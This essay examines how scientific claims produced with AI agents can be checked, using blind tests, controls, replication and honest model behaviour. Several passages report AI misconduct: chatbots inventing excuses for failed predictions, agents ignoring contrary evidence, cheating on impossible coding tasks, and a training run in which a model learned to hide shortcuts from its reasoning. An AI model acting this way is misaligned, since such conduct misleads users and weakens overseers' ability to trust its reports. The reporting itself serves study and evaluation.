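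Langmuir had no explanation. He was describing the test from memory years later, and it may have been less secure than it sounded. Another laboratory that rebuilt the apparatus occasionally found readings bunched at particular positions, and suggested that the operator could feel sticky places on the track through the hand wheel. When a motor moved the contact, the readings were no more bunched than expected by chance. This shows that an operator's hand can add unintended information to the readings, though it doesn't explain how Allison recognised the bottles.

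Passing a blind test shows that somebody can tell the samples apart, but not how. If a real effect always passes, and a false one passes one time in 50 because of an unnoticed clue such as the order of the bottles, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 50. Using 200 bottles instead of 20 hardly raises the ratio, because the same clue would identify all of them. A second test in another building, with other people preparing the samples, would probably not contain that clue, so passing both tests could give a ratio of 2,500.

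### What agents do with unwelcome results

When the experts stayed silent, ChatGPT gave Brooks an excuse. The main experiments on agents measure whether the agents take a failed prediction into account, which is a slightly different problem.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a YouTuber who asked several chatbots what happens when someone holding a pen at both ends lets go of one. They predicted that the pen would swing down. The YouTuber then let go of one end on live video but kept the pen level with the other hand. ChatGPT answered, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

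The article mainly discusses a much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in an unknown solution. It could add reagents, heat the sample or try a flame test, and a program calculated what a chemist would have seen. The sample was limited, so the agent had to choose its experiments carefully. Other tasks included working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and finding the layout of a hidden electrical circuit.

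The researchers then analysed the written record of 619 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the three models tested, labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, change of belief or commitment, and marked which steps depended on which.

| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored evidence at least once | 68% |
| The agent made a claim and did not test it | 53% |
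| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent changed a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

Changing the software around the model made little difference. Showing the agent the first steps of a successful attempt helped with routine procedures, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, it improved only after seeing nearly the whole solution.

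The 26% figure may make the agents look worse than they are, since an agent that guesses right the first time has nothing to revise. The figure also has no human baseline, and chemists ignore inconvenient results too. The labels are probably sound, since the labelling model agreed with human experts about 96% of the time on 25 records. The larger limitation is that the models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

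In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They made altered copies of the data for each question. Some copies lacked the evidence for the right answer. In others, they reversed the evidence, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different cell type, so that the data supported another answer.

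On the original data, the Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly. Without any data they got 83%, so they could answer most of the questions from prior knowledge. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in only 61% of runs. In one run with the relevant gene deleted, the agent noted that PECAM1 was not in the dataset, then chose PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". The score was 41% when Zhang and Li counted a correct answer as grounded in evidence only if the agent also reacted to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence.

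A biologist might also distrust data that contradict a textbook, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. If an agent had written "this contradicts what is known about the gene, so the labels may be switched", somebody could have checked the labels. The sample is small, at 18 questions.

Zhang and Li found that blinding the agents was a partial remedy. On the ten questions about particular genes, they replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near the level of guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They had already been able to analyse the data, but knowing the genes' names had made them less likely to follow it.

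These experiments show that agents often leave a belief unchanged when the evidence goes against it, but they don't show how often agents invent an excuse. A written record of beliefs would make both failures easier to spot. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that planned their own work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never explicitly revised a belief. The paper proposes a protocol that ties each change of belief to specific evidence, so a reader could see if a failed test had changed nothing.

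### A supporting paper in ten minutes

Agents will also build a scientific case for a false claim when someone tells them to. *PseudoBench* (June 2026) gave seven research systems 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. The claims came from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for fringe theories, and the researchers excluded any that were open to real scientific dispute. For each claim, the systems had to plan and carry out the research, then write a complete paper supporting it, which took an average of 3.5 to 14 minutes, depending on the system.

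The best "resistance" score was 27.4%, for an agent called OpenClaw. The worst was 15.4%, for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0% to 4%. The systems resisted less on physics, engineering and earth science than on mathematics or mysticism. The researchers suggest this is because mathematical claims are easy to check and mystical ones sound unscientific, while a false claim in physics comes with formulas and experiments that the systems can elaborate.

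OpenClaw's 27.4% is a resistance score, not the share of claims it rejected. GPT-5.4, which also powered six of the seven systems, marked each paper for how professional it looked, how faithfully it kept to the claim and how persuasive it was. The resistance score is 100 minus the average of those three marks, so a polished paper that refuted the claim could get 100 for appearance and zero for the other two, and still have a resistance of only 67%. The marking seems reasonable, since a person who marked 100 of the papers largely agreed with GPT-5.4.

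The instructions matter more. When the researchers gave Codex a neutral prompt instead of telling it to support the claim, the share of papers that rejected the claim while appearing to do the task rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. That share includes only papers with the lowest mark for preserving the claim, so some of the others may have weakened it. *PseudoBench* is therefore mainly evidence about how agents follow instructions. A well-made paper from an agent is very weak evidence for its claim until the person vetting it has seen the prompt.

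### Forty-one new materials, then thirty-six

A robot laboratory can make a claim harder to judge, because the same system may choose the target, run the experiment and decide whether it worked. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, in which software planned recipes for inorganic powders, robots carried them out, and software interpreted the results. The paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days.

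The A-Lab team had been open about its 17 failures, but critics objected to the successes. In the 2024 paper *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The critics argued that the automated reading of these patterns was unreliable. They also pointed out that the predictions gave each element its own places in the crystal, although in real crystals two elements often share places at random. They thought many of the products looked like known materials with this kind of disorder.

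The software started with an expected result, as Davis and Barnes did. A pattern that fits the predicted compound is weak evidence if a known compound fits almost as well, so the test has to examine features that differ between the two. An ordered crystal often produces a few weak extra peaks that the disordered version lacks. If the predicted compound is ordered and those peaks should be visible but are missing, the compound probably isn't there.

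In 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about both the structures and the novelty. According to a summary of the correction, a manual re-analysis checked by reviewers confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and left four uncertain. The paper no longer counts those four. It now uses "novel" to mean new to the software that made the predictions, a much smaller claim than new to science, and its title says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

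The critics were therefore largely right about novelty, but the re-analysis supports most of the identifications. The correction was legitimate because it withdrew part of the claim and left the rest open to testing. Another laboratory could test what remains by making several of the 36 compounds and having someone who does not know the predicted structures identify them.

OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 are a more recent laboratory result with a reported failure rate. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to five target molecules. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets and the rest did not, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

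The low figure makes the claim easier to evaluate, because a reader can compare it with how often unrelated proteins appear to bind in the same test. If they do so 1% of the time, 11 hits in 100 would practically never happen by chance. If they do so 8% of the time, chance alone would give 11 or more hits in about 18% of such experiments. To evaluate the claim about GPT-6.2's own contribution, a reader would instead need to compare the result with designs that the specialised models produced and chose by themselves.

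### Write the refuting result first

The author should write down, before the experiment, which result would make them give up the claim. This is the decisive test that Rousseau's pathological scientists never got round to. For example, suppose an agent proposes an additive that should make a glue 20% stronger. The author could write:

"We will break 24 joints, 12 with the additive and 12 without. If the joints with the additive are not at least 10% stronger on average, we will withdraw the claim. We will exclude a joint only if the clamp slips, and the technician must record the slip before reading the force."

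The last sentence deals with excuses in advance. Joints whose clamps slipped should be excluded, but a technician who has already seen a disappointing number will be very tempted to remember a slip. Barnes could have agreed on a limit for gas in the tube and checked for gas before each run.

Models are good at thinking of reasons why an experiment might fail, so the author can ask a fresh model for a list before the test and turn each plausible reason into a check. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that agents should also state the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. If an agent can't name any, the claim is not ready for laboratory testing.

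Pre-registration means publicly recording the prediction and the planned analysis before seeing the data. A dated entry in a public registry is enough. It prevents the author from quietly lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% afterwards, and it lets readers find out about tests whose results were never published. It does not prevent someone from running the experiment privately first and registering it once it has worked. If an AI agent did the work, its complete log and the dates on the raw data files help rule that out. The author may still change the plan, as long as the paper reports the original one and presents the new analysis as an idea that still needs testing.

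### Blind everyone who takes a reading

Someone who takes no readings should put the samples in random order, give them meaningless labels and keep the key secret until all the results are in. The two conditions also have to involve the same work for the assistant, who may otherwise give them away, as Hull did by sitting back in his chair. It is best to agree on the pass mark beforehand. If each of 12 trials has two possible answers, luck alone would produce 10 or more right answers about 2% of the time, and 9 or more about 7% of the time.

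An agent that reads images or spectra needs blinding too, and it can notice clues that a person would miss. While Zhang and Li were developing their tests, an agent found an old file name stored inside a compressed file and worked out from it that they had swapped two genes. They then rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program. Someone blinding an agent should do the same and remove the hypothesis from the prompt, the project folder and any memory the agent keeps from earlier sessions.

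Sometimes a person can't avoid knowing the condition, for instance because the treated samples are a different colour. An instrument can then record the raw signal, and someone else can score it without seeing the samples.

### Include a control that must fail

A control that must fail is a version of the experiment without the supposed cause. If the effect still appears, something else is producing it. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had achieved cold fusion. They said deuterium atoms were fusing inside a metal electrode in a jar of heavy water and giving off heat. An obvious control was a cell filled with ordinary water, which has almost no deuterium, but Rousseau notes that they reported only cells with heavy water. If a cell with ordinary water had also produced excess heat, that heat could not have come from fusing deuterium.

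Their own measurements already gave reason to doubt the claim. The heat they reported implied about 100 trillion fusions a second, which should have released enough neutrons to kill everyone in the room. They reported about a billion times too few neutrons. They attributed most of the heat to "a hitherto unknown nuclear process", which explained the missing neutrons without predicting anything that other people could look for.

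The right control depends on the claim. For a designed protein, it can be the same building blocks in a scrambled order. For an agent that interprets data, Zhang and Li's altered files are a good model. The person checking gives the agent the original data, a copy without the crucial measurements, and a copy in which those measurements support the opposite conclusion. If the agent reports the same discovery from all three, its report is not evidence about the experiment.

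The experiment also needs a control that should succeed, such as a protein already known to bind the target. Without one, nobody could tell whether the samples failed because the claim is wrong or because the instrument was broken, and the author would be right to reject the result.

### Have someone with no stake repeat it

Latimer's work on the Allison effect shows how a replication can mislead. He had learned the method from Allison, he was looking for dim flashes by eye, and he had bet ten dollars on the result. A replication is more informative if the people doing it gain nothing from a success, use their own materials and apparatus, and take the readings blind. If several laboratories repeat an experiment without blinding it, they may all reproduce the same bias.

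Automation can help by turning the method into instructions that another laboratory can run. *Highly-automated, high-throughput replication of yeast-based logic circuit design assessments* describes how a remote robotic laboratory repeated another group's tests of yeast cells engineered to behave like simple electronic circuits. The robotic laboratory collected about a hundred times as much data as the original experiments, and its results mostly agreed with theirs. But a robot that follows the original instructions exactly will also repeat any mistake in them, such as specifying a supplier whose ingredient is contaminated. At least one attempt should therefore change the supplier, the instrument or the way of measuring the effect.

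If the outside group finds nothing, the original team may still be right that something differed between the laboratories. The team should name the difference, predict what will happen when the outside group corrects it, and let that group try again.

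## How models should behave when someone brings them a discovery

An outside laboratory usually hears of a claim after months of work, but a model that helps with the work is involved from the first message. It can suggest a control before anyone has bought materials, or help explain away a failed one. Developers say they want models to suggest controls, but have had mixed success in training them to do so.

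### What the developers ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. Under the February 2025 version, outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models were already supposed to express uncertainty and not lie or be sycophantic. Two months later, the company released a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw because it flattered users. The rule against sycophancy was sound, but training on thumbs-up ratings had rewarded flattery.

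In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. They are not supposed to change with the mood of a conversation, as they did for Brooks. The current Model Spec, which OpenAI announced on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values. One is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

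In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that decides what the user really wants and acts on that. The model should point out what the user has overlooked and leave the decision to them. So if someone wants to publish a doubtful theory, the model should tell them why it is doubtful, and can then still help with the writing.

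Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules, as Mowshowitz notes. It asks Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of giving empty validation. It also says that if Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, reporting this is fine, and much better than getting around the requirements.

Mowshowitz mainly complains that in many of the new Spec's examples, several principles lead to the same answer, so the examples are little help with hard cases. A theory that is interesting, sincerely meant and probably wrong is one of those hard cases.

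Models do not follow these rules consistently. OpenAI conceded in October that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The most systematic figures are for the previous version. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 test prompts covering all its text-only policies and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. GPT-4o complied with 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. But the prompts were short, everyday exchanges, and Guo and Wolfe had yet to add longer or adversarial ones, so a model with a high score could still call a user's theory revolutionary late in a long conversation.

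### One verdict for every author

Suppose a user pastes in a proof and writes, "I've worked on this for six years and I think it's finally right." A good answer would be: "Step 4 divides by a − b, which is zero in one of the cases you need. The proof fails unless you can handle that case separately." The model should give the same answer if the user says the proof is by a famous professor or a rival.

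A model should also give the same answer if the user simply insists. In a study by Fanous and colleagues that Batista and Griffiths cite, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are sometimes right. The model should change its verdict only for a reason it had not considered, such as an argument that a and b can never be equal.

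A model should consider the author's track record only when it has little other evidence, and it can tell the user when that is so: "I've only seen a summary, so my estimate is mostly based on how often claims like this turn out to be true."

That answer also gives the user some idea of the odds. When someone asks whether a new theory of gravity is as important as it looks, the model might answer: "Probably not. I'd guess the chance that it holds up is below 1%, mainly because it doesn't yet predict anything that current theory gets wrong. If you can show me a calculation of Mercury's orbit from it, I'll revise the number." The model should admit that the 1% is a guess, since nobody has measured how often such claims hold up. The guess is still more useful than "fascinating", because it shows the user how far the theory is from being established.

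Bao and colleagues found that asking a model to judge more harshly does not help much. It helped in most cases to show models a particular scientist's ideas and have them judge as that scientist would, though not significantly for the model that could search the web.

Training on experts' ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, which avoids the problem that one person's 6 may be another's 4. They then trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, to give each hypothesis a score s, so that the chance of the scientist preferring A to B would be

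1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the scientist preferred either hypothesis, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance that the scientist preferred the higher-scoring one. The training also pushed the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. A model trained this way can't give every hypothesis a similar, fairly high score, because it has to predict which one the scientist preferred.

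The new model beat the best general-purpose judges by up to 27% on pairs held back from training, and it predicted the scientists' preferences better than one peer reviewer typically predicts another's. General-purpose models asked to compare two hypotheses directly were right only 53% to 61% of the time, and their preferences shifted when the researchers reworded the question. Three leading reward models, trained on people's general preferences, did about as well as chance on novelty. The kind of approval a model is trained on therefore seems to matter a great deal.

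However, these ratings are scientists' opinions of untested ideas, and the scientists considered a hypothesis more probable and more feasible the more it resembled their own work. Some of that bias may be justified, since they had already studied the questions involved. But a chatbot trained to please them could easily learn to mark down ideas for being unfamiliar.

### Suggesting the test, and accepting the result

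A user writes, "The plants that heard music grew 8% taller. Why does music help?" The model should question whether the effect is real before offering explanations such as vibrations or growth hormones. It could reply, "Music may not help at all. With nine plants in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance, or one shelf may get more light. You could swap the shelves, start new plants, and have someone measure them without knowing which ones heard the music."

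This answer gives the null hypothesis and a decisive test although the user asked for neither. Models seldom do this unprompted, and giving them more information doesn't seem to help. Bao and colleagues found that even research systems with live web search rarely proposed a null hypothesis, and that models still rarely did so when they could read a paper's introduction. Batista and Griffiths found with their number puzzle that a prompt to look for counterexamples only partly helps.

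Training on failures may be more promising. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on failed attempts to make crystals, which laboratories normally leave unpublished. The program chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. It was a specialised program, not a chatbot, so the result shows only that failed experiments contain usable information missing from published papers.

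Another approach is to have a second model criticize the first. Bisht and colleagues doubt that this can help much, because the critic chooses among drafts that the first model has written. If no draft includes the possibility that the music had no effect, the critic can't select one that does. They cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success and the software around it for 1.5%. Their argument is strongest against critics that only rank drafts. A critic that sends a draft back with a specific objection can get a new one, although a critic built on the same model may well miss what the first model missed.

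Now suppose the user repeats the experiment and writes, "Nothing this time. Could the speaker have been too quiet?" The model could answer, "It could, but I can think of a reason for almost any failure, so this explanation only counts if you test it. I'd measure the volume, repeat the experiment once at the original level, and decide now to drop the claim if the plants still don't differ."

The model has rightly explained the failure, since speakers do break, but it has attached a prediction to the explanation and limited the number of explanations. No experiment seems to have measured how often models do this. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In simulated discovery tasks by Ding and Li, which Bisht and colleagues describe, models could extend known results in small steps but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. The user's wording matters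 too. Someone who asks "What went wrong with the test?" has assumed that the claim is right, and the *PseudoBench* results suggest that agents reject false claims much more often when the request is neutral.

### Counting attempts and admitting failure

When a user asks an agent whether it found anything in a survey, the agent should report how many analyses it ran along with the finding: "I ran 214 analyses. The strongest result links long commutes to poor sleep, with p = 0.002. If the analyses were independent, chance alone would produce a result this strong about a third of the time, so I would treat it as a lead and test it on next year's survey."

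The arithmetic is simple (1 − 0.998²¹⁴ is 0.35), but getting an accurate count is difficult. An agent's own count can be unreliable, as GPT-6.1-Sol's was on the minimum wage data. The software that runs the code can keep the count instead and add it to every report, so the model can't omit it and developers don't have to train the model to disclose it.

A model should be able to say that it could not find a proof, even when a user needs one by the evening. It could write, "I could not prove this. The argument works for even n, but for odd n the induction step fails, and I don't know how to repair it." This answer is useful because someone else can start from the odd case.

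Developers test for this by setting tasks that can't be done. The right response is to report that the task is impossible, and a model cheats if, for example, it writes code that passes the tests without doing the job. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of cheating:

| Model and impossible task | No warning | With a prompt against cheating |
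|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |

A prompt warning against cheating nearly halved Mythos Preview's cheating on code, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the screen tasks when told not to. Such a warning is therefore worth adding, but it isn't reliable. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may do better or worse.

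A system can also withhold its answer when the answer fails a check. Aletheia did this for 488 of the 700 Erdős problems it tried, which was much better than confidently presenting 700 proofs. But most of the answers it did offer were flawed because its checker was also a language model, and nobody knows how many correct proofs it withheld. When Lean does the checking, a proof with a false step never reaches the user, but a valid proof of the wrong statement still can.

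### Sending the user to a specialist

If a user writes, "I'm emailing the security agencies tonight," the model should say something like, "Please wait, because nobody who knows cryptography has looked at this. You could ask a cryptographer for a small puzzle to test your method. If you haven't been sleeping, I'd suggest talking to someone you trust first."

ChatGPT urged Brooks to write to the agencies, so he needed this answer around the end of the first week. In a comparable example in the new Spec, the model can mention that the user might regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides. The same approach suits a patent application, a resignation letter, or anything else that a person can't easily undo.

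A referral can also come too early. If chatbots sent everyone with a theory to a physicist, physicists would stop reading the messages, including those from people like Barreto. Before suggesting a specialist, the model can help the user write the claim as one testable sentence and run any checks that take under an hour. The exception is a user who seems unwell, who needs a doctor or a friend regardless of the state of the theory.

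### How training for honesty can backfire

Developers can try to train these behaviours by rewarding them and penalising their opposites, but Google accidentally found a problem with this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see what the model is doing.

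Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

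If the 26% is roughly the increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The ones the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80, so anyone who judged it by that reasoning would have thought it was improving slightly, even though the ones it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

In a similar run at Google, the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence.

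To see why, suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and the grader deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning admits to a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an admitted shortcut score lower than honest work, but an unadmitted one still scores higher than both. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so a model can learn to hide shortcuts without intending to deceive. The result changes if the grader examines the work rather than the admission. If it catches 80% of shortcuts, admitted or not, and gives those zero, both kinds average 0.2 and honest work scores highest.

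*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar mismatch in experiments with open models. The researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning now described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty doesn't measure honesty, and perhaps the models could satisfy it most easily by changing the solution but not the reasoning.

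The same thing could happen with discoveries. If developers penalise reports that mention 200 analyses, they may get reports that mention only three. Penalising words like "groundbreaking" may produce a model that still approves of everything, but in a measured tone. Both models would look more honest but be harder to check.

This evidence doesn't count against training for honesty. Google's result comes from one small run that penalized the model's reasoning, a practice Google says it avoids for this reason. The result does suggest that developers should reward reports for matching the facts, which they can check with logs, planted errors and problems with known answers. Admitting that nothing worked should earn at least as much reward as a false claim of success that the grader misses. This is hard to arrange unless the grader misses very few false claims.

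### The cost of too much doubt

If a developer made a model doubt everything, it would never accept a false discovery, but it would also reject real ones. It would usually be right, since most claims of a grand new theory are wrong, but it would have told Shechtman that his diffraction pattern was a mistake. It would discourage newcomers more than established scientists, who have colleagues to tell them that the model is wrong. The reader who felt crushed by eggsyntax's list of warning signs kept going, but others will give up, and any discoveries lost this way will go unnoticed.

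People who want encouraging models also argue that early ideas are supposed to be rough. They think someone with half an idea needs a collaborator who will see where it goes, and that a referee can come later. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI dropped the section of its Spec that asked models to be curious, because he thinks curiosity is more than style.

If a model praises every idea, its praise contains no information. Someone with a good idea may give it up for a worse one that got the same response. Someone with a bad idea loses weeks, as Brooks did, and possibly much more. Indiscriminate praise also hurts newcomers whose work is sound, because specialists who receive hundreds of theories praised by models stop reading unsolicited mail.

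Much of this disagreement comes from treating a low chance of success as a reason to stop. A test is worth doing when the chance of success times the value of success is greater than what the person gives up to run it. At a 1% chance, an hour's test makes sense if a true result would be worth more than 100 hours of work, but resigning from a job almost never does. A model can therefore write, "This is probably wrong, but you can check it in an hour," which is honest about the claim and still encourages the person to test it.

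### Measuring both errors at once

A test of a model's judgement should contain equal numbers of true and false claims. If 99 claims in 100 were false, a model that rejected everything would score 99%. The table shows how four imaginary models might do on 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Rejection divides the odds by |
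|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 100 | 100 | 50% | 1 | Never rejects |
| Doubts everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | Never accepts | 1 |
| Lenient | 95 | 60 | 67.5% | 1.6 | 8 |
| Strict | 40 | 5 | 67.5% | 8 | 1.6 |

The encourager and the doubter get the same score and are equally useless. The lenient and strict models also tie, but they are useful for different things. A rejection from the lenient model is worth taking seriously, and so is an acceptance from the strict one. The overall score alone hides this difference, so developers should publish both error rates.

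The test should also require a probability for each claim. One way to score these is to square the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. If half the claims are true, a model that always answers 90% or always answers 10% averages 0.41, one that always answers 50% averages 0.25, and one that gives true claims 80% and false ones 20% averages 0.04. The instructions must state that half are true, or a model that starts from realistic odds will look too pessimistic.

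Choosing the claims is harder than scoring them. The true ones could be results that appeared after the model's training ended and have since passed a formal check or a replication. The false ones could be withdrawn manuscripts, failed replications, and sound papers with a deliberately planted error. Some true claims have to look strange or come from amateurs, and some false ones have to look professional, because otherwise a model could do well by judging style. The set should also include true claims that an effect is absent.

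Testers should then give the model each claim several times in separate chats, once with no author named, once as a professor's work and once as the user's own cherished idea. The claim is equally true or false each time, so any consistent difference in the verdicts is bias. To catch the drift that misled Brooks, testers can ask for a verdict at the start of a conversation and again after forty friendly messages that add no evidence.

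Two hundred claims would be enough to identify the encouraging model but not to measure the strict one precisely. If the strict model accepts 5 of 100 false claims, its underlying rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, so its acceptance might multiply the odds that a claim is true by anything from 4 to 18.

The test should use equal numbers of true and false claims, but claims in the real world are not evenly split. If 100 out of 100,000 claims were true, the strict model would accept 40 true claims and 4,995 false ones, and the lenient model would accept 95 true and 59,940 false. Which model is better depends on how much work the next check takes. For explicit counterexamples like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, a computer can test all 60,035 claims that the lenient model accepts, so there is no reason to use the strict model and lose 55 true ones. If each claim needs a month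 in a laboratory, even the 5,035 claims that the strict model accepts are far too many to check.

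## What laboratories, journals and archives should require

Even if a model assesses claims well, its user or the user's employer still decides when to announce a result and how much evidence to release with it. In 1989 two chemists and a university announced cold fusion and left most of the checking to others.

### Cold fusion by press conference

Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton wanted more data before they published, but they also wanted to be first. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was pursuing the same idea and was due to speak about it in May. According to Rousseau, the two groups agreed on 6 March to send their papers to *Nature* together on the 24th, and to meet at the Federal Express office. The two sides later described that meeting differently. Pons and Fleischmann sent a preliminary paper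 to another journal on 11 March and held a press conference on the 23rd. When Jones heard about it, he faxed his own paper to *Nature* a day early.

The chemists told reporters they had dozens of confirmations and promised limitless clean energy from seawater. They had not published their method, so physicists in several countries tried to copy the experiment from the few details available. The journal rushed the paper into print and then had to publish 19 corrections, one of which added a missing co-author.

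Nobody could produce the heat consistently. On 10 April researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, but they withdrew the claim three days later because their detectors gave false readings when warm. Pons and Fleischmann's own evidence for neutrons was a peak in the gamma-ray spectrum half as wide as the narrowest their detector could resolve. Blondlot's circle had similarly reported fine detail in a beam three millimetres wide.

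The Utah physicist Michael Salamon and a large group of colleagues took measurements in Pons's laboratory for more than five weeks. They found no products of fusion, whether or not the cells were giving off heat. Pons replied that maybe they should have searched harder.

Meanwhile, the University of Utah had asked Congress for $25 million, and the US energy secretary had called for an outside review. In its July draft, the review panel called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. Scientific American reports that in November the panel recommended against special funding or research centres but remained open to studies through the usual channels. A second review in 2004 found the claims no more convincing, according to Physics Today's *Cold fusion gets chilly encore* (2005).

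The first DOE review took more than twenty scientists six months, according to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). Most of that work would probably have been unnecessary if five weeks of Salamon's measurements and a test of one cell with ordinary water had come before the press conference. Requiring journal publication would not have helped, because Pons and Fleischmann's paper appeared in a journal within weeks.

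### How AI companies' announcements differ

AI companies also announce their own results, compete to be first and have products to sell. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) object that companies often publicise mathematical results on "market timelines", through press releases and blog posts with no research paper. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that the union's secretary general does not expect every mathematician to agree with every sentence.

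The best announcements of 2026 came with evidence that outsiders could check immediately, whereas in 1989 nobody outside Utah could do the same for Pons's cold fusion experiment. For example, anyone who distrusted OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could run the Lean check on the day it came out.

A Lean file doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what people told it, or whose ideas it used. The company holds that information, so outsiders depend on its word about as much as physicists depended on the chemists' word about cold fusion in March 1989. Laboratory claims have no equivalent of a Lean file. The closest substitute is releasing the full method, the raw data and, where possible, some of the material on the day of the announcement.

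Laboratories have good reason to release results quickly if they release the evidence too. Other researchers can stop working on a solved problem, and many more people can look for mistakes. Specialists simplified the refutation within days, and OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after posting them. But a company that releases hundreds of manuscripts at once also leaves people who never agreed to check them with that work.

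### Forty thousand papers in a month

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the latest month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held back for a closer look has risen even faster than the rejection rate.

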